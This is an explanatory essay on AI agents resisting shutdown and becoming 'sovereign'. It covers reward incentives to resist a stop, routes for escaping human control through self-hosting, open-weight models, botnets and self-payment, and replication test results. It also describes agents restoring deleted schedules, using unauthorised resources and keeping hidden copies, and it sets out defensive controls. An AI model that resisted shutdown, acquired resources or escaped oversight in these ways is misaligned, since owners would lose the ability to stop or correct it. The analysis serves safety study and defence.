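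| Saved state and a successor ready to take over | The work's dependence on this particular agent | A reason to protect the notes |
| Stop instructions that take priority over every task | The agent's reason to put its tasks before a shutdown | Upkeep when nobody has asked it to stop |
| A fixed budget | None of the premises, though it limits how much upkeep the agent can afford | A reason to find money elsewhere |

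Human Progress recommends goals that apply only while the agent is running and remain subject to further instructions. But the exact wording matters, because an agent told to send as many invoices as possible while it is running could still send more by running for longer. The instruction "Send the invoices due by Friday, then stop" avoids this.

The essay also suggests setting an agent's reward to zero if it resists shutdown, but this could backfire. Suppose the agent has earned 40 points out of a possible 100 when the owner tells it to stop. If it stops, it keeps the 40 points, whereas resisting gets it 100 if it succeeds and nothing if the owner catches it. Resisting therefore gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of getting caught is below 60 per cent. An agent that hasn't earned anything yet has nothing to lose by resisting. Language models pose a further difficulty because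 rewards shape them during training, and a penalty can discourage only the resistance that the trainers detect.

An agent also shouldn't obey everyone who tells it to stop. Human Progress rejects the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that a robot must protect its own existence, and proposes that an AI be indifferent to shutdown by authorised people. But the agent has to know who is authorised. One of the OpenLife agents accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. An agent that careless could easily shut down a business because a stranger asked it to. Agents need to guard their passwords and files against intruders, and their owners need a verified way to stop them that the agents can't change.

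End dates are the easiest of these choices to undo by accident. An agent that receives two new tasks a day can expect at most 14 on a one-week contract, compared with 730 on a one-year contract. But if the one-week contract renews automatically every Friday, an agent that knows this can expect 730 over the year anyway. If the owner decides on renewal after reading the agent's report, the agent has a reason to make the report persuasive. The owner would do better to base renewal on evidence the agent doesn't write, such as bank records of payments received.

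## How far is unasked upkeep from an agent that humans cannot stop?

An owner can stop an agent by cancelling a contract, however strong the agent's reasons to continue. The bicycle firm's agent keeps its files on a hosting platform, calls a model that runs on Anthropic's machines, and pays for both with the firm's card. The owner, the host and Anthropic can each end its work. Adding an alarm at three in the morning leaves all three able to stop it, and the agent would have to do much more to prevent that.

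| What the agent does | Example at the bicycle firm | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Does upkeep within its permissions | Adds a second alarm | The owner, the host and Anthropic |
| Uses resources that nobody granted it | Opens a second hosting account with the firm's card | The same three, plus the second host, once somebody notices |
| Obstructs a stop | Restores its schedule whenever the owner deletes it | The hosts, Anthropic, and the owner by cancelling its access keys |
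| Runs on machines that no overseer controls | Moves its notes to a server it pays for itself, with a model Anthropic can't switch off | Perhaps only whoever runs that server, if anyone can find it |

To reach the last row, an agent would need more than copies of its files. Its notes on another server are useless without a model, and if the agent relies on Claude, Anthropic can cancel the access key. The agent would have to steal a model's weights or switch to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run. Switching is much easier, and might even suit an agent that keeps itself running only for its tasks, because any model that could do the work could use its notes. But the agent would still need a machine powerful enough to run the model, and some way to pay for it.

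### Persistent and sovereign agents

In autumn 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Sovereign Agents*, a report by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers about agents in roughly that position. In March, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) had already answered a US government request for information about the security of AI agents.

Hayum distinguishes sovereign agents, which pursue their own survival without limit, from "persistent" ones, which also run outside human control but have a fixed goal they could complete. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta attacked real organisations during security tests that summer, and Hayum counts them as persistent.

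The bicycle firm's agent would fit neither description well. If it escaped and kept chasing invoices, it would have a fixed goal that would never be complete. It would pursue survival only as a means to that goal, so it might still stop if it learned that the firm had closed.

The report also lists seven capabilities, which *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026) summarises. An agent that can sustain its own hosting and change its own directives has "minimal sovereignty". "Expanded sovereignty" adds acquiring resources, growing a distributed population, coordinating agents, resisting shutdown and self-improvement. An agent could therefore be minimally sovereign without being able to resist shutdown, and people could easily stop some such agents once they found them.

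Hermes, an AI agent that writes a blog, scored its own behaviour against the list in a post. It reports that it edited its own job description that week, adding recovery steps to the program that supervises it, and admits to changing its directives. But it runs on a server in somebody's house, and that person pays the electricity bill. Nobody seems to have checked this account. Still, it is a plausible example of how ordinary upkeep could put an agent on the list while leaving it completely dependent on its owner. Of the two capabilities in minimal sovereignty, sustaining hosting is much harder to acquire by accident.

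### Three routes to sovereignty

Hayum describes three ways an agent could become sovereign. Somebody could tell it to survive, or give it a task so long or difficult that it never ends. The agent could also conclude that preserving itself is the best way to do its task.

The portfolio argument combines the endless task with the conclusion about survival. Even if the argument holds, an agent might do no more than repair its schedule. It becomes sovereign in Hayum's sense only if it also escapes human control and pursues survival without limit.

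There is much less evidence for these two routes than for the first, in which agents are told to survive. Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora* relays the report's example of Conway, the platform behind the Automaton. But Conway's makers told those agents to earn enough to cover their own upkeep, so it illustrates only the first route. The summer's escapes show that agents can break out of a test while pursuing a goal they could complete. In neither case did an endless task turn an agent into a sovereign one. For that possibility, the report relies on reasoning like Omohundro's and on the expectation that agents will get better at acting on it.

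Hayum and his co-authors are careful about timing, writing that "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) puts the worst outcome in its headline, but the report makes that outcome conditional on the agents building infrastructure that is resilient, decentralised and hard to trace.

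Several of the report's eight recommendations are meant to keep that condition from being met. Hayum wants developers and government agencies to test for sovereign agents in secure environments. He wants new laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and the payment system, and to make people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm those agents do. He also wants the United States to lead an international effort to limit the release of open-weight models, and proposes a public-private group modelled on the one companies formed to fight the Conficker computer worm.

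### What models have managed in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested the parts of replication separately. Its 2025 evaluation, RepliBench, covered obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a system, installing them on another machine and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. Given ten attempts at each task, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in only nine groups. The models had particular trouble with passing identity checks and setting up agents that would keep running.

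The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that two leading models had scored above 60 per cent on its replication tests. It had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously and thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, though more capable models have come out since.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR considered what could prevent capable agents from multiplying on a large scale if they had to earn money, get processors and avoid the authorities. It found no decisive barrier. This doesn't conflict with the institute's results, because METR didn't test models and was judging agents much more capable than the ones available at the time.

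An agent that scores 60 per cent on separate tasks has a much lower chance of completing a job that requires all of them. Suppose replication takes ten successes in a row and an agent manages each one 60 per cent of the time. It will get through all ten in about six of every 1,000 attempts. But if 100 such agents each try once, independently, there is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. People who disagree about the danger are often thinking about different probabilities, either that a typical agent will succeed or that at least one of many will.

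### Ball's case that such agents are inevitable

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, calls an agent self-sovereign if it pays its own bills and nobody can unplug it because its weights aren't all in one place. He thinks such agents are inevitable. Companies will develop some of the necessary abilities anyway, because they make models useful to businesses, and he thinks others come with greater intelligence. An agent with a long-term objective may then find it rational to protect its money, access keys and copies. Good training at one company can't prevent this, because nobody can impose that training on every company in the world.

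Ball also says he has met people, some of them well-resourced, who intend to release self-sovereign agents. This is his best argument that such agents are inevitable, and it does not depend on drift or on any conclusion an agent reaches about its task. It therefore gives little reason to think that an agent employed to send invoices would become self-sovereign.

He does name one limit built into the technology, the cost of running a large model. He expects competition to push freelance rates down until they barely cover an agent's compute, and guesses that many agents will turn to crime. He says he has no idea how many could earn enough to keep running.

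Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, is less certain about the near future. Hetzscholdt wrote in September that no frontier model could yet replicate itself from start to finish, and that the main obstacles were identity checks and persistence rather than raw ability. The AI Security Institute found the same weak points in much older models. But Hetzscholdt expects these obstacles to weaken, partly because nobody can recall open weights and because new payment systems let agents buy their own compute.

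Running out of money still stops some agents. On the platform iLands, agents have to pay for their own compute, and Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad* reports that 173 of them were dormant in September because they had run out of money. One called Wren offered a local newspaper on Long Island a 700-word article for $75. At the end of September, it wrote in its log that it had five days of resources left and had not earned anything. The dormant agents were a tiny share of the more than 89,000 that the company counted in early October, but this is little evidence of how many of the others were earning enough to cover their costs.

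An agent running on hijacked machines would avoid both the bill and the identity check. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that a swarm like July's but more capable could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he expected it to use a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Anthropic has tested parts of this idea, according to Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*. Anthropic's researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 connected Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, the bicycle firm's agent would take a month to write what it now writes in a day, not counting the time it spends reading.

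In a separate experiment, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had to spread through a network of eight simulated devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had made the devices easy to access, and GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model on them that had not been shown to spread by itself. The researchers estimated that small models could have that ability by the end of 2026. The results weaken the claim that replication requires a data centre, but an agent limited to 0.39 tokens a second could do little even if humans could not stop it.

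### One escape or a growing population?

Ball could be right that some self-sovereign agent will exist and wrong to expect that it would spread. A population of copies grows only if each one makes more than one successful copy, on average, before it stops. The condition is

copies made per day × days that each copy lasts > 1

Suppose a copy lasts 20 days before its money runs out or its host removes it, and replicates once every 30 days. Each copy then leaves two-thirds of a successor on average. A hundred copies would be followed by 67, then 44, and would die out after about 300 in all. If each copy lasted 40 days instead, it would leave one and a third successors on average, and the hundred would grow to about 1,800 after ten generations.

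Identity checks reduce the number of copies made, while payment controls and alert hosts reduce how long each copy lasts. None of these measures has to work every time, because their effects multiply. If an identity check blocks half of all attempts and hosts find copies twice as fast, the figure falls to a quarter. Hetzscholdt recommends a similar approach, in which weights, access keys, money, compute and network access are each under a separate control that somebody can withdraw.

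Ball's own proposal, in Hyperdimensional, is also an identity system. Every agent would have a permanent identifier, tied to a responsible person where there is one, so that institutions could freeze a criminal agent's assets and shut it out of legal business. He says nobody is close to building this system. He opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents because he thinks it would push the lawful ones into crime. Unlike Hayum, he suggests that people may need more open-weight models to defend themselves, since he thinks sovereign agents will come anyway.

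### What an agent could drift into

An agent could easily drift into upkeep within its permissions, and probably into using resources nobody gave it, because each act can be small and look like part of the job. ROME's mining at Alibaba is one example. Dagens PS describes a more recent case, in which agents on Tencent's cloud service tried more than 2,600 times to get data from Alibaba's map service. Volunteers investigating the traffic hid a tip about a free AI service in their preliminary report, and the agents wrote to that service's mailbox, which the volunteers controlled. Tencent later said the activity came from an evaluation of an outside model. The agents may have been trying to get more compute, or may only have been following a lead that seemed useful for the task.

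An agent could also begin to obstruct a stop by accident. Suppose the bicycle firm's agent once lost its alarm in a crash, and wrote a script that checks every hour and restores the alarm if it is missing. The script does this whether a crash or the owner removed the alarm. If the owner deletes the alarm at noon, the script restores it by one o'clock, although the agent has never reasoned about being shut down. If the owner then deletes the script and the agent writes another in a different folder, accident is a much less likely explanation.

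War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* notes that some of July's agents accepted the end of their own run to help the rest. Stopping one agent in such a group may do little to stop the work.

An agent that had to get beyond its overseers' reach by itself would need to act persistently. It would have to find a host, pass or avoid identity checks, install a model and keep paying, then repeat much of this whenever an account closed. A habit of copying notes would not be enough, because each obstacle needs a different response. An agent that kept overcoming these obstacles would have either its own continuation as a final goal or a very strong attachment to its tasks.

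After an escape, drift by retention could matter again among the copies, which could also learn from one another. Anthropic's researchers tested a version of this learning with the small model Qwen3.5-9B. Successive copies set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware and passed on notes about what had failed.

People can also make an agent hard to stop without the agent doing anything to resist. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, a separate paper with the same title as Hayum's report, argue that an agent can inherit its resistance to being overridden from the infrastructure it runs on. If it holds the only keys to its money and runs on a decentralised network, there may be no single company that can switch it off. An owner could put an ordinary invoicing agent on such a network. This might cause no trouble as long as the agent stopped when asked, but if it malfunctioned, the owner would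 have no other way to stop it.

Neglect can produce a milder version of the same problem. An owner who has kept a list of the agent's accounts and access keys can close them all in an afternoon. But if the agent has spent a year making small repairs that nobody asked for or wrote down, the owner may cancel the hosting contract and believe the agent has stopped, while a copy on a second server keeps sending reminders to customers.
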